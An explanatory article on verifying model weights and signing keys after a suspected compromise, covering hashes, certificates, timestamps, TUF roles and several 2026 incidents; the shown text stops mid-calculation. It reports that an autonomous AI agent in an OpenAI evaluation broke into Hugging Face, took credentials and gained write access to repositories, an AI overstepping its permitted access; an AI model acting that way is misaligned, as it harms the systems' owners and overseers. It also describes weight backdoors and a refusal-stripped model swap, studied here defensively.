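# Verifying and readmitting model weights and signing keys after a suspected compromise

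## Signing keys, model weights and what a suspected compromise puts in doubt

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. A large model has billions of them, stored in one or more files that other people download, adapt and run. Nobody can tell by reading the numbers whether they are the ones the developer produced. Google (2025) called them "uninspectable" when it announced a tool for signing models. Some developers therefore attach a digital signature to the files, as software companies have long done with programs. They create the signature with a signing key, a secret that only the developer should hold.

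If someone may have stolen the signing key or changed the weights, everyone who relies on them has to decide what to accept next. Readmission is the decision to accept a key, a version of the weights or a machine after a suspected compromise. It is hard mainly because an attacker can often produce the same evidence as the rightful owner.

### Keys, hashes, signatures and certificates

A signing key is the secret half of a key pair. The developer's computer generates both halves together. The secret half makes signatures, and the public half checks them. The developer can give the public half to anyone because there is no practical way to work out the secret half from it.

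Signing starts from a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows how to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. The signing program combines the hash with the secret key to produce the signature, a small piece of data that travels with the file. To check the signature, a program takes the file, the signature and the public key, and returns yes or no. A yes means that the file is bit for bit the one the signer had and that the signer could use the secret key, but it doesn't identify the signer.

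The user also needs the right public key. If it comes from the same server as the weights, an intruder who replaces one can replace both. The usual remedy is a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, organisation or site. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates and sign them with their own keys. To check the certificate, the user needs the authority's public key, and perhaps a second authority's key to check that one. The chain ends at a trust anchor, a public key that a verifier accepts without using another key to verify it. Under one definition in *trust anchor*, a glossary page from the US standards agency NIST, the key is trusted because it was built into hardware or software, or delivered securely by a separate route.

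### One weight file, from developer to user

Since March 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA has signed each version of the models it hosts in its online NGC Catalog, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security. The guide also sets out the signing steps.

Suppose the developer has a folder that holds the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units the model reads. The signing program computes a hash for each file. It can hash portions of extremely large files separately so that several processors share the work. It then writes a manifest, a list of every file with its hash, puts it into a standard layout and signs it, so one signature covers the whole folder. The signature is in a separate file, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues,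 2025) points out that this lets users check a model without repackaging it. The developer uploads everything to a model hub, a site from which people download models.

The user's software first traces the certificate back to a trust anchor and checks that the name in the certificate is one the user has decided to accept. It then checks the signature on the manifest. Finally, it recomputes the hash of each local file and compares it with the one in the manifest. If any hash doesn't match, the whole check fails. CoSAI recommends running the check straight after the download and, ideally, again just before loading the model.

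If the check succeeds, nobody changed the files between signing and checking, not even a hostile hub. The signature doesn't prove that the model performs well, behaves fairly or is the newest version. An old version keeps its valid signature, so an attacker can present it as current, which is called a rollback attack. The checking software also has to be sound. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, from December 2026, describes a flaw, now fixed, in the signing service Sigstore that let an attacker with one stolen login token forge valid signatures indefinitely.

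### Four kinds of compromise

A suspected compromise can mean at least four things, and how much a valid signature proves depends on which of them happened. One intrusion may cause several.

An attacker can copy a signing key and leave the original in place, so the owner may never be sure that it happened. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 a malicious version of Axios, a popular programming library, ran inside the automated process that signs the company's Mac applications, which had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI concluded from the timing and order of the steps that the attacker had probably not stolen the certificate, but treated it as compromised and replaced it. The evidence of theft was stronger in May. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware on two employees'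 devices led to intrusions into code repositories that contained signing certificates, and that the attacker stole some credentials. OpenAI found no misuse and again replaced its certificates.

Once a thief has copied a signing key, a valid signature proves only that the file has not changed since the owner or the thief signed it. The thief can sign files on a private computer, unseen by the owner, for as long as anyone accepts the key. Signatures made before the theft are still good, but they are hard to tell from later ones because whoever signs a file can write any date into it.

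**The attacker used the key without copying it.** Some organisations keep a signing key inside hardware that signs files but does not readily release the key. An intruder on the connected computer can still send it files to sign, as apparently happened to the Linux company Red Hat in 2008. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) says that, to software that checks signatures, the ability to get arbitrary files signed is "indistinguishable from possession of the key". A valid signature therefore proves no more in this case than it does after the key has been stolen.

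The owner is somewhat better off, though, because the attacker can sign nothing more once the access ends, and good records might list every bad signature. Completing that list can be difficult, as the certificate authority DigiCert found in 2026 when an intruder took over support computers and obtained the codes that release approved certificates. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) reports that DigiCert revoked 60 code-signing certificates, giving notice that nobody should accept them any longer. All were genuine, but some had been issued to the wrong person. DigiCert tied 27 of them to the attacker, including 11 that outsiders had linked to malware and brought to light. It revoked the other 33 because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them.

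**Someone altered the weights before the developer signed them.** An insider could do this, or an outsider with access to the training systems. The change might be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. The developer signs the altered file in good faith with a sound key, so every user's check will pass. The signature proves only that the developer signed exactly this file and that nobody has changed it since. Replacing the key would not help. Google says that signing lets users trust a model on the assumption that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. CoSAI suggests signing once at the end of training and again at publication, since an insider could tamper with the model in between. Comparing the two signed hashes would expose such a change.

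Signatures work well when someone has altered the weights after the developer signed them, because the hashes no longer match and the check fails. In this case, a matching signature still shows that the file is the one the developer signed. But the check only helps if someone runs it on the copy that is actually in use.

A model's behaviour can change greatly without any key being involved, as happened at Prime Intellect, a company that runs models for customers over the internet. According to its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced one deployment of a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek with a publicly available copy that someone had modified to stop it refusing requests. The substitute answered customers for about 53 hours. In the company's later tests, it refused 1 of 100 harmful prompts in one set, down from 98, and none of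 240 in another, down from 198. Scores on two capability benchmarks had not changed, so a customer who watched only the quality of the answers would have had little reason to suspect a swap. Customers also could not check the weights against a hash, because they received only the model's answers.

### Theft of weights and alteration of weights

People call weights "compromised" both when someone has copied them and when someone has changed them. Copying breaks secrecy and lets the thief run the model, sell it or strip out its safeguards. The file on the developer's disk is unchanged, as is its hash, so the developer can go on using it. The developer's own copy becomes suspect only when someone has altered the weights, which breaks their integrity. Openly published weights have no secrecy to lose, so only alteration can compromise them, and it caused all the harm at Prime Intellect.

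The July 2026 intrusion at the model hub Hugging Face was mostly a breach of secrecy. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI agent system got into internal datasets and took several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. That is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than comparing every file with a hash recorded beforehand and kept elsewhere. A stolen credential that permits writing as well as reading would also let an intruder make changes.

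Model weights work as well as before if someone steals a copy. But a signing key becomes worthless once it is copied, even though the key itself is unchanged, because it is only useful while a single party holds it.

### Two replacement keys that look alike

Suppose a developer signs with key A, and the users' software accepts only A. On Monday an intruder copies A. On Wednesday the developer notices, generates a new key B, and sends out a notice signed with A, saying that A has been stolen and asking users to accept B from now on. The intruder generates key C and sends out the same notice with C in place of B, also signed with A.

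Both notices pass when the users' software checks them against the public half of A. The dates don't help, since the intruder can put any date on a notice. The order of arrival shows at most who was quicker or who controls the network. If users reject both notices, they are left with A, which the intruder also holds. The intruder can also use A to sign an apparently authentic revocation of B, telling users not to accept it. When the Linux distribution Fedora feared in 2008 that its signing key had been compromised, it sent users the new key in a package signed with the old one.

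The example also shows why an attacker who could use a key only briefly is nearly as dangerous as one who stole it, because a single signed notice naming C still works after the attacker loses access to the key.

Honest key changes are routine, so users can't treat a change by itself as a warning sign. On 23 September 2026, Microsoft (2026) changed the certificate it uses to sign packages for its .NET programming platform. It asked customers who check certificate fingerprints to add the new one as soon as possible, and a forger could send much the same request.

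A certificate authority can settle the matter if it vouches for B and refuses to vouch for C. This works unless someone has deceived the authority, as happened at DigiCert, or the authority's own key is in doubt. The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026) reports that the Go programming language blocked eight authority keys. Programs rebuilt with the update reject any certificate chain that uses those keys, but outsiders can't assess the decision because the reason for it is undisclosed. If the key in doubt is the trust anchor, no higher key can verify it.

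Choosing between B and C therefore requires evidence that the holder of A cannot produce alone. But Samuel and colleagues believe that no update system can stay secure against an attacker who has all its keys and can answer its users' requests. Against a weaker attacker, this evidence can come from several sources.

- The developer can set a threshold, for instance three signatures out of five separately held keys, so that the thief of one key cannot approve a replacement.
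- Users' software can apply a hold-down, a fixed time for which it must observe a new key before accepting it, and the real owner can object in the meantime.
- A transparency log, a public append-only record that anyone can check cryptographically, can reveal to an owner signatures that the owner never made.
- The owner can confirm the new key through an independent channel, as OpenAI did by publishing the fingerprint of its replacement Mac certificate on its help site.
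- For weights, someone can repeat a step such as quantization, the conversion to lower-precision numbers that saves memory, from a trusted original and see whether the resulting file has the same hash.
- Where users have no file to examine, remote attestation can supply a signed hardware report of the software, and sometimes the weights, that a machine has loaded.

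## Deciding what to distrust, and from what date

A developer who replaces a suspect key may have years of files signed with it. Responders can't safely accept them all, because a thief may have signed some, but rejecting them all would disable good software and cut users off from good weights. They therefore try to find the earliest date the key could have been stolen, and trust only the signatures they can show were made before then.

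### Dating the theft

The suspected window opens at the earliest moment an intruder could have reached the key, which may be long before anyone notices a problem. To find that moment, responders start from the last time they can show the key was safe, such as the day someone rebuilt the server that holds it. They then look for the first later event that could have exposed the key, such as a malicious program running or an employee copying the key to the wrong place. If the logs have a gap between the two, the cautious choice is to start the window at the last safe time, because a theft during the gap might have left no trace.

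If the attacker may have copied the key, rather than only using it in place, signatures made after the intrusion ended are suspect too.

These dates are easy to get wrong. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* (NewMaxx, 2026) summarises DigiCert's own report on its 2026 breach. Staff found an infected support computer on 3 April, a day after the attack, dealt with it and concluded that they had contained the incident. They had not checked whether monitoring software was running on every exposed machine, and they did not notice a second infected computer, the source of the stolen certificates, until they reopened the investigation on 14 April.

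### What a trusted timestamp adds

Because a thief can write any date into a signature, a useful date has to come from somebody the thief doesn't control.

Timestamp authorities certify that a signature existed by a given time. The developer's software sends the authority a hash of a new signature. The authority adds the current time, uses its own key to sign both, and returns the result, which the developer stores with the file. Anyone with the authority's public key can then check the timestamp. Someone who steals the developer's signing key can also request timestamps, but will get only the current time. To backdate one, the thief would also need the authority's key or its help.

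A record of the file's hash from before the theft can also show that the file came from the developer, if the intruder could not have changed the record. It has to come from someone who knew the file as the developer's, such as a customer who wrote down the hash after downloading it. The age of a hash alone proves only that the file existed, because a thief could have deposited a malicious file in a public archive months before stealing the key and signed it afterwards.

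Suppose a developer rebuilds its signing server on 8 June, then finds a malicious program there on 20 June and removes the signing key. The logs first show the program on 12 June, but they are incomplete for the days before, so the period of distrust starts on 8 June. Three weight files carry signatures made with the removed key.

| File | Date written by the signer | Independent evidence | Decision |
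|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 June | Trusted timestamp of 2 June | Keep the signature |
| Chat model | 3 June | None | Distrust the signature |
| Coding model | 10 June | Trusted timestamp of 10 June | Distrust the signature |

The chat model may well be genuine, but a thief could also have written the 3 June date. If a customer recorded the file's hash on 4 June and still has the record, the developer can compare it with the file's current hash and keep the file if they match. A record on the signing server would not be reliable, because the intruder could have rewritten it. The coding model has an authentic timestamp, which puts its signature inside the window. A responder who started the window on 12 June, when the logs first show the program, would have kept that model. The developer can still use the file if it matches a copy from the training system, after signing it again with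 a new key.

All three decisions depend on the opening date. If investigators later learn that the intruder had reached the key by 30 May, before the rebuild, the base model's timestamp no longer helps either.

Windows applies the same rule using a revocation date, which the certificate authority sets when it revokes a code-signing certificate. Windows can go on accepting signatures whose trusted timestamps are earlier than that date, so malware still passes if the date is too late, and genuine programs fail if it is too early. In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found that authorities had set some dates wrongly, which left signed malware valid after the certificate was revoked. They also found that failures in distributing revocations left some computers trusting revoked certificates.

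Those measurements describe Windows code signing in 2018. In April 2026, DigiCert avoided the dating mistake by setting each certificate's revocation date to the day it was issued, so that no signature could have a timestamp from before the revocation. NewMaxx warns that the effect on programs already in circulation still varies, because systems treat timestamps differently and not all of them check for revocations.

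NIST takes a similar position in its *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020). An organisation has to stop using a compromised key to protect anything new, but it may still use the key to check existing signatures under controlled conditions, if its policy and the risks allow. The organisation in the example could therefore keep the base model, but whoever wants to keep it has to justify doing so.

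### OpenAI's two certificate replacements

OpenAI had to make these decisions twice in the spring of 2026. Both cases depended on notarization, a check that Apple runs on Mac software. Developers who distribute programs outside Apple's store send each version to Apple, which scans it for malicious content and records its approval. By default, macOS checks for both this approval and the developer's signature when someone first opens a downloaded program.

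In the Axios case of 31 March, the signing process that ran the malicious library had access to both OpenAI's signing certificate and its notarization material. OpenAI used these for ChatGPT Desktop, Atlas and two versions of the Codex programming tool. A thief who got both could have signed a fake ChatGPT and submitted it to Apple under OpenAI's name.

OpenAI judged that the certificate was unlikely to have been stolen, based on the timing and order of the steps. Such evidence can be strong. For example, a malicious program that finishes before the certificate arrives can't steal it. But OpenAI did not publish the times, so outsiders can't check its reasoning.

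The company hired an outside forensics firm and reviewed every notarization made with the old signing material, all of which it had expected. It also checked its published applications and found no unauthorised changes. The notarization review was useful because Apple issues the approvals, so a thief who submitted a fake would have left a record. But the review could not reveal a program that someone had signed and never submitted.

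OpenAI then arranged to stop new notarization with the old certificate, released new versions of its applications under a new one, and announced on 10 April that it would revoke the old certificate on 8 May, 38 days after the malicious program ran. It gave two main reasons for waiting. A new fake would lack Apple's approval, so macOS would block it unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. Immediate revocation might also stop people from opening genuine copies, and the company wanted to give them time to update from within the application. It promised to revoke sooner if it saw any misuse.

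On 13 May, five days after that revocation date, OpenAI announced the TanStack case. The two infected employee devices did not yet have new protections that the company was introducing after April, including a minimum release age for software packages. This time the attacker certainly stole credentials from repositories that held signing certificates. OpenAI described its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as affected, but did not say whether the attacker had stolen them.

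The certificate OpenAI had to withdraw in June was apparently the precautionary replacement it had introduced in April, which had come under suspicion within weeks. ChatGPT Desktop version 1.2026.051 was the first release signed with the April certificate, and version 1.2026.118 was the last signed with the certificate withdrawn in June.

OpenAI repeated most of its April response. It reviewed past notarizations, blocked new ones, re-signed all its applications and set the Mac revocation for 12 June, 30 days after the announcement. It reported no malware signed with its certificates. It also presented the notarization review as confirmation that nobody had signed unexpected software with the keys, but the review could not establish this because notarization records cover only Mac programs submitted to Apple. They would not include a Windows program signed by a thief, or a Mac program that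 a thief signed but never submitted.

### The price of waiting

Waiting to distrust a key is worthwhile if it prevents more harm to genuine users than it allows a thief to cause. The expected harm from waiting is the chance that someone stole the key, times the number of people a thief would deceive each day, times the loss to each, times the number of days. The harm waiting prevents is that of disabling genuine software for people who would have updated given time.

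Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thief with the key would deceive 200 people a day, each of whom would lose $1,000, and that revocation is delayed by 28 days. If theft were certain, waiting would cost $5.6 million. Immediate revocation would disable the application for 250,000 people who would otherwise have updated during those 28 days, costing each of them $2 in lost time, so waiting saves $500,000. Suppose also that a notarization block would stop nine out of ten deceptions.

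| Chance that someone stole the key | Expected harm from waiting, no block | Expected harm from waiting, with block |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $280,000 | $28,000 |
| 50% | $2.8 million | $280,000 |

If the chance of theft is 5%, waiting costs less than the $500,000 it saves, with or without the block. At 50%, waiting makes sense only with the block. Waiting breaks even at about a 9% chance of theft without the block and about 89% with it.

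The April case looks like the first row of the table. OpenAI thought theft unlikely, and the block left a thief with little advantage over any other criminal. A fake ChatGPT without Apple's approval would need the victim to override a warning, much as an unsigned program would. Another reason to wait, which the arithmetic leaves out, is that an application that no longer opens cannot update itself. Its user has to look for a new copy, and people searching for a download are the most likely to find a fake. OpenAI was worried enough about fake installers to warn users against links in emails, messages and advertisements.

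The weak point in the case for waiting is the size of the saving. OpenAI explained the delay by saying that revocation might block new downloads and first-time launches, but elsewhere in the same notice it wrote of blocking launches in general. If macOS would have blocked only first launches, most people who already used the applications would have lost nothing, and new users could have downloaded the new versions immediately. If immediate revocation would have affected only 10,000 people in the example, the saving falls to $20,000, and waiting is the worse choice once the chance of theft passes about 4%, even with the block. The block made the delay fairly safe, but whether the delay was necessary depends on what revocation would have done to installed copies, which OpenAI's notice leaves unclear.

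In May, the chance of theft was higher and the block covered less. The reasoning still held for the Mac applications, as long as few people override warnings. But Apple's notarization doesn't stop fake Windows programs, and OpenAI didn't give a revocation date for its Windows certificate or explain any delay in revoking it. OpenAI's promise to act sooner if it saw misuse also depended on somebody noticing, and a thief who signs a file on a private computer doesn't have to enter it in a transparency log.

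### Mozilla and DigiCert revoked at once

Mozilla had much weaker evidence of theft than OpenAI had in May, but it treated old signatures more strictly. In August 2026 it disclosed that someone had accidentally put an unencrypted signing key into one of its private code repositories. Mozilla used the key to sign Firefox and Thunderbird downloads for Linux. Kovacs reports in *Mozilla Issues New Firefox GPG Key Following Exposure* that only a small group of developers could open the repository, and all of them already had other access to the key. Mozilla reviewed the available audit records and found no sign that an outsider had obtained the key.

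There was still some reason for caution. Everyone who copies a repository also copies any key in it, so unencrypted copies of the key may have existed on several computers that the repository's audit records don't cover.

The key was a subkey, a working key certified by a primary key. Mozilla had no reason to doubt the primary key and used it to sign the old subkey's revocation. The new subkey came into use about seven months before its predecessor was due to expire. Because the primary key stayed in place, users did not have to choose between two equally convincing replacements.

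OpenPGP, the signature format that Mozilla uses for these files, lets an owner give a reason for revoking a key. The key's past signatures remain valid if the owner marks it as retired or superseded, but they all become suspect if the owner marks it as compromised. The Hacker News (2026) decoded Mozilla's revocation of a subkey, dated 6 August, and found the code for a compromised key, with the note "We no longer trust this key." Older Firefox and Thunderbird downloads signed with that subkey therefore stop verifying once a user imports the revocation. Mozilla had let five earlier subkeys expire since 2015 and had never revoked one.

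By choosing that code, Mozilla gave up the signatures on genuine files to guard against a theft it had no evidence of. The decision makes sense because it did little harm. Installed copies of Firefox kept working, and most users had nothing to do. It affected people who check old downloads by hand and some Linux users who had to replace the key themselves. CyberInsider reports that these Linux users' software could show the import as successful while leaving the old key in place.

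Mozilla could have been more selective by telling users to keep any old download that independent evidence dated to before the exposure. But The Hacker News points out that Mozilla has not disclosed how long the key was in the repository, so outsiders can't tell when the exposure began. They also can't rely on Mozilla's signed lists of file hashes, because the same subkey signed those. A Linux distribution that recorded the hashes of its Firefox packages at the time has better evidence than the signature now provides.

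DigiCert's situation was different because criminals had already used some of its certificates to sign malware. Outside reports of misused certificates began arriving on 5 April, and staff first handled them as routine complaints. DigiCert revoked each certificate within 24 hours of identifying it as suspect, and SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* puts the end of the process at 17 April. The revocations therefore came up to twelve days after the first reports. A company that counts its 24-hour deadline from when it recognises the problem can meet that deadline and still leave users exposed for much longer.

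Immediate revocation probably also did little harm for most of the 27 certificates tied to the attacker. They came from orders that customers had placed but not yet collected, so little genuine software was likely to have been signed with them. The decision was less clear for the other 33. NewMaxx explains that the attacker may have seen the codes that release them. Any customer who had already signed a program with one of them had to get a new certificate and sign the program again. DigiCert accepted that disruption for up to 33 customers, which is far less than the disruption of disabling an application on every Mac that has it.

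Disruption grows quickly when distrust extends further up the chain. Around the same time, Microsoft's Defender security software mistakenly flagged DigiCert's root certificates, the trust anchors for all the certificates below them, as malware. Help Net Security reports that Defender removed them from some Windows computers until Microsoft corrected the error. By revoking 60 individual certificates instead, DigiCert avoided disrupting its other customers.

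### "No evidence of tampering" and "verified clean"

After the July 2026 intrusion into its systems, Hugging Face had to decide whether to distrust files as well as keys. In its first statement, on 16 July, it reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and hosted applications, but described its container images (packaged programs ready to run on a server) and published software packages as "verified clean".

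When a search finds no sign of compromise, how reassuring that is depends on where people looked, how complete the logs were and whether an intruder could have avoided leaving a trace. The result can become less reassuring as investigators learn more about what the intruder could do. "Verified clean" implies that someone compared each item with a trustworthy record of what it should contain. If that record is sound, the comparison will reveal any change, including one that left no trace in the logs. Later findings about the intruder weaken this claim only if they show that the record itself was open to tampering.

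Hugging Face later explained part of the checking in a detailed technical timeline, published on 27 July and summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The intruder, an AI agent running in an OpenAI evaluation, had gained permission to write to some of Hugging Face's source-code repositories. Hugging Face reviewed these repositories and found no unauthorised changes to the code, its branches or the automated workflows that build software from it. It also compared the published container images and packages with their expected digests (hashes), and they matched. These checks support the phrase "verified clean", at least if the intruder could not have altered the expected digests.

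The wording about models also became firmer. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which says that apart from five datasets, no customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages "were affected". That sounds like a finding about the files themselves, but the summary doesn't explain how it was reached. The digest comparison that noze describes applies to images and packages. Unless the models were compared in a similar way, the firmer wording may rest on the same kind of evidence as the original statement, though from a more thorough search.

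Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* for treating access, modification and publication separately. The agent read some repositories and had permission to change them, while Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that reached users. Even if no altered package went out, the intruder could have had the power to alter one. Dubach also notes that Hugging Face's finding of no writes to an internal database covers only the machines it examined. As noze observed, all of this was Hugging Face's own account, with no independent forensic confirmation at that point.

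Hugging Face could be stricter with its own servers because it had clean images to rebuild them from. The agent had left code from security exercises across the company's systems, and staff had trouble telling it apart from genuine malware. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that staff rebuilt any system they had doubts about, replacing about a third of the infrastructure. A hub that stores other people's models often has no second copy that it can treat as the original, so it has to ask the uploader or rely on older hashes.

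Users of a model can make the comparison themselves. The timeline dates the agent's first recovered action to 9 July, while Dubach dates its entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July and the end of its access to 13 July. The window is safer if it starts on 9 July. Someone who recorded a model's hash before then, and stored it outside Hugging Face, can compare it with the hash of the current file. If they match, the file did not change during the intrusion, even if the logs are incomplete. Users have no such record for a model uploaded on 12 July, so the best reference is the copy the uploader kept.

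## Replacing a key when the old one may be stolen

A developer who stops using a suspect key still has to get a new one to users whose software accepts only the old one. The Linux distribution Fedora had this problem in August 2008 and used the suspect key to introduce the new one.

### Fedora and Red Hat in 2008

*An update on the Fedora August 2008 intrusion* (Frields, 2009) reports that the intruder got in with a copy of a Fedora administrator's login key, which had no passphrase. Staff last signed packages at 01:00 on 12 August. By 08:10 the intruder had installed an altered version of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, and at 22:31 an altered version of rpm, the program that signs and installs Fedora's packages. The altered rpm could have recorded the signing key's passphrase the next time someone signed. But 19 minutes later a scheduled job failed and sent the administrators an error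 message, which they began to investigate. Nobody had signed anything in the meantime, so Fedora concluded that the intruder never had the passphrase.

Fedora replaced its signing keys without proof that the old ones had been stolen. Frields (2008), in *Infrastructure report, 2008-08-22 UTC 1200*, explained that it did so because packages reach users through many mirrors that other people run. Getting the new key to users was harder than creating it, and according to Fedora's *New Key Discussion*, nobody could think of a foolproof way to automate the delivery. The planners considered sending the new key in a package signed with the old one, but rejected the idea because users would still have to step in at the next update. Togami (2008), in *New Key Discussion v2 for FESCO Meeting*, proposed it again. The package would contain the new key and the address of a new download location, where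 Fedora would put copies of all its packages signed with the new key. A later update to rpm would delete the old key, using what Togami called an ugly hack.

If the intruder did have the old key, delivering the new key this way did not protect users against a rival package signed with it. Users could check the new key independently against the fingerprint on Fedora's website, but Edge (2008), in *Fedora distributes new keys*, noted that they had to compare it by hand. A Fedora developer replied that the update program, when set to answer yes to every question, imported the key without asking the user.

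The change was still worth making, because a thief who had copied the encrypted key file might have guessed the passphrase months later, when most users would have moved to the new key. But that benefit depends on removing the old key, and removal was slow. In a March 2009 discussion on a Fedora mailing list, Till complained that some Fedora 8 packages still needed the old key, which made the switch useless for anyone who installed them.

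In the same month, an intruder obtained real signatures from Red Hat, the company that sponsors Fedora. Red Hat's *OpenSSH blacklist script* (2008) reports that the signatures were on a small number of OpenSSH packages for versions 4 and 5 of Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Red Hat was confident that none of these packages had gone out through its own update service. It released newer OpenSSH packages and a script that checked a computer for the tampered ones.

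A list of bad packages is enough only if the intruder did not copy the key, and the evidence on that is incomplete. Samuel and colleagues report that Red Hat thought the key was safe because it was in custom hardware that releases it only to someone with physical access. *New Red Hat Signing Keys* (Cox, 2007) describes such hardware for the key that signs version 5. But version 4 still used an older key, which Red Hat kept on a hard disk with a passphrase. Unless Red Hat moved the older key into hardware during the following year and a half, its explanation covers only one of the two keys.

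### How TUF divides the signing

At both organisations, a package needed only one key's signature to be accepted. Samuel and colleagues cite the two incidents in the paper that introduced The Update Framework (TUF), a design for update systems that can survive the theft of some of their keys. TUF splits signing among four roles, each with its own keys and threshold. Each role signs metadata, a small file that describes other files. For a developer that publishes model weights, the roles would work as follows.

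- The root role signs a list of the public keys and the threshold for every role, including root itself.
- The targets role signs a list of the weight files, with the size and hash of each. It can delegate part of the list, for instance to the team responsible for one model.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version numbers of all the targets metadata, so that nobody can combine lists from different dates.
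- The timestamp role signs a very short file that identifies the current snapshot. A server signs it again at frequent intervals.

The timestamp key has to be online because a server uses it automatically. The Update Framework's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows an online key for the snapshot role too, but advises keeping root and targets keys offline so that someone who breaks into the server can't reach them. It suggests that timestamp and snapshot metadata expire after a day, and root and targets metadata after a year.

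A client, the user's updating software, first updates its root metadata, then downloads the timestamp, snapshot and targets metadata in that order. It checks each file's signatures against the keys listed in the root metadata, and that each file is the one the previous file pointed to. Finally, it downloads the weights and compares their hash with the one in the targets metadata.

The next table, adapted from Samuel and colleagues' analysis, shows what happens if a thief has enough keys to meet a role's threshold and can also answer clients' requests.

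| Roles whose keys the thief has | Can install a malicious file | Can hide new versions | Can mix files from different dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until other metadata expires | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until targets or root metadata expires | Yes |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until root metadata expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

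The row for targets alone is less reassuring than it looks, because an intruder who controls the server probably already has the online timestamp and snapshot keys. That intruder would then need only the offline targets keys to issue a malicious update. Samuel and colleagues make the same point about projects that automate the timestamp and snapshot roles.

For TUF, Samuel and colleagues also assume that the developer's internal processes are secure, so weights altered before signing pass every check. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that TUF assumes a single trusted repository and cannot establish which of several repositories has authority over a name. A TUF client can verify that a model is the one the hub's operators meant to serve, but not whether the user should have gone to a different hub.

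### Moving from one root version to the next

All key replacement in basic TUF is done through the root metadata. To withdraw a stolen targets key, for example, the root holders sign a new version of the metadata that omits that key. They replace their own keys the same way, which is TUF's biggest improvement on what Fedora did.

Suppose root version 7 lists keys 1 to 5 with a threshold of three, and an intruder steals key 1. The developer creates key 6 and writes version 8, which lists keys 2 to 6 with the same threshold. The holders of keys 2, 3 and 4 sign it. Under The Update Framework's specification, a client that has version 7 then does the following.

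1. It asks the repository for version 8 by number.
2. It checks that at least three of the keys listed in version 7 signed the new file.
3. It checks that at least three of the keys listed in version 8 signed it too.
4. It checks that the version number is exactly 8, saves the file and asks for version 9.
5. When the repository has no further version, it checks that the last one has not expired.

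The signatures of keys 2, 3 and 4 count in both step 2 and step 3, because both versions list those keys. The thief has only key 1, so can't get a rival version 8 past step 2. Step 2 authorises the change. Step 3 mainly guards against mistakes, by showing that enough of the newly listed keys belong to people who can sign with them. The two thresholds can differ. If version 8 had a threshold of four, the file would need signatures from three keys on the old list and four on the new one.

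The client moves one version at a time and ignores the expiry dates of the versions in between, so a computer switched on after three years can still follow the whole chain. But this makes retired keys dangerous. A computer still on version 7 trusts that version's keys even if the real repository has reached version 12, so a thief who gathers three of them can offer it a false version 8. The holders of retired root keys should therefore destroy them.

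If the thief has three current root keys, the thief and the developer can each produce a valid version 8. Each client accepts the one it receives first and then rejects the other side's files. A client that accepted the thief's version 8 will reject even the developer's version 9, because it no longer accepts the keys used to sign it.

### Old versions, hidden versions and inflated version numbers

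An attacker can also misuse signatures that the rightful owner made, for example by passing off an old version as current in a rollback attack. To prevent this, TUF clients store the version numbers of the metadata they have accepted and reject any lower number.

A freeze attack gets round that check because it never offers the client an older version. The attacker keeps serving the files the client already has, so the client never learns about a newer version. Expiry dates limit this. If timestamp metadata lasts one day, a client that has had no fresh copy by the next day can report a problem. The client still can't force the attacker to hand over the update, and it needs an accurate clock. Samuel and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change a computer's clock may be able to hide the expiry.

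Freezing is a serious risk after a theft, because a client that hasn't received the new root metadata still accepts the stolen key. An attacker who controls the repository can withhold version 8 without having any root key. If the attacker also has the timestamp key, they can keep sending the client timestamps that look fresh, and the client won't detect the freeze until some other metadata expires. With the suggested expiry times, that takes about a day if the snapshot key is safe, but perhaps as long as a year if the attacker has that key too. Keeping the snapshot key offline gives better protection against freezing but requires more manual signing.

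A fast-forward attack uses a client's rollback protection to block the developer's updates. Say the current timestamp metadata is version 412. A thief with the timestamp key signs version 4,294,967,295, the highest number some clients can store, and one of these clients saves it. The developer discovers the theft, replaces the key and publishes version 413. The client treats this as a rollback and refuses the update. The developer can't fix this by publishing a higher number because the client can't store one. A thief who also has the snapshot key can do the same to the version numbers of the targets metadata.

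Recovery therefore requires deleting the client's record of the versions it has seen. When new root metadata changes the timestamp or snapshot keys, a TUF client deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot metadata, so it has no stored version number to compare with version 413. Deleting this record would normally expose the client to rollback, but it is safe here if the developer has replaced the timestamp key, because the client no longer accepts the key that signed the old timestamps. Root metadata can't be fast-forwarded because the client accepts only the next version number in sequence.

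### How much protection a threshold gives

Let each of five root keys have a 5% chance of theft during a year, independently of the others. With a threshold of three, a thief needs at least three of them. The chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

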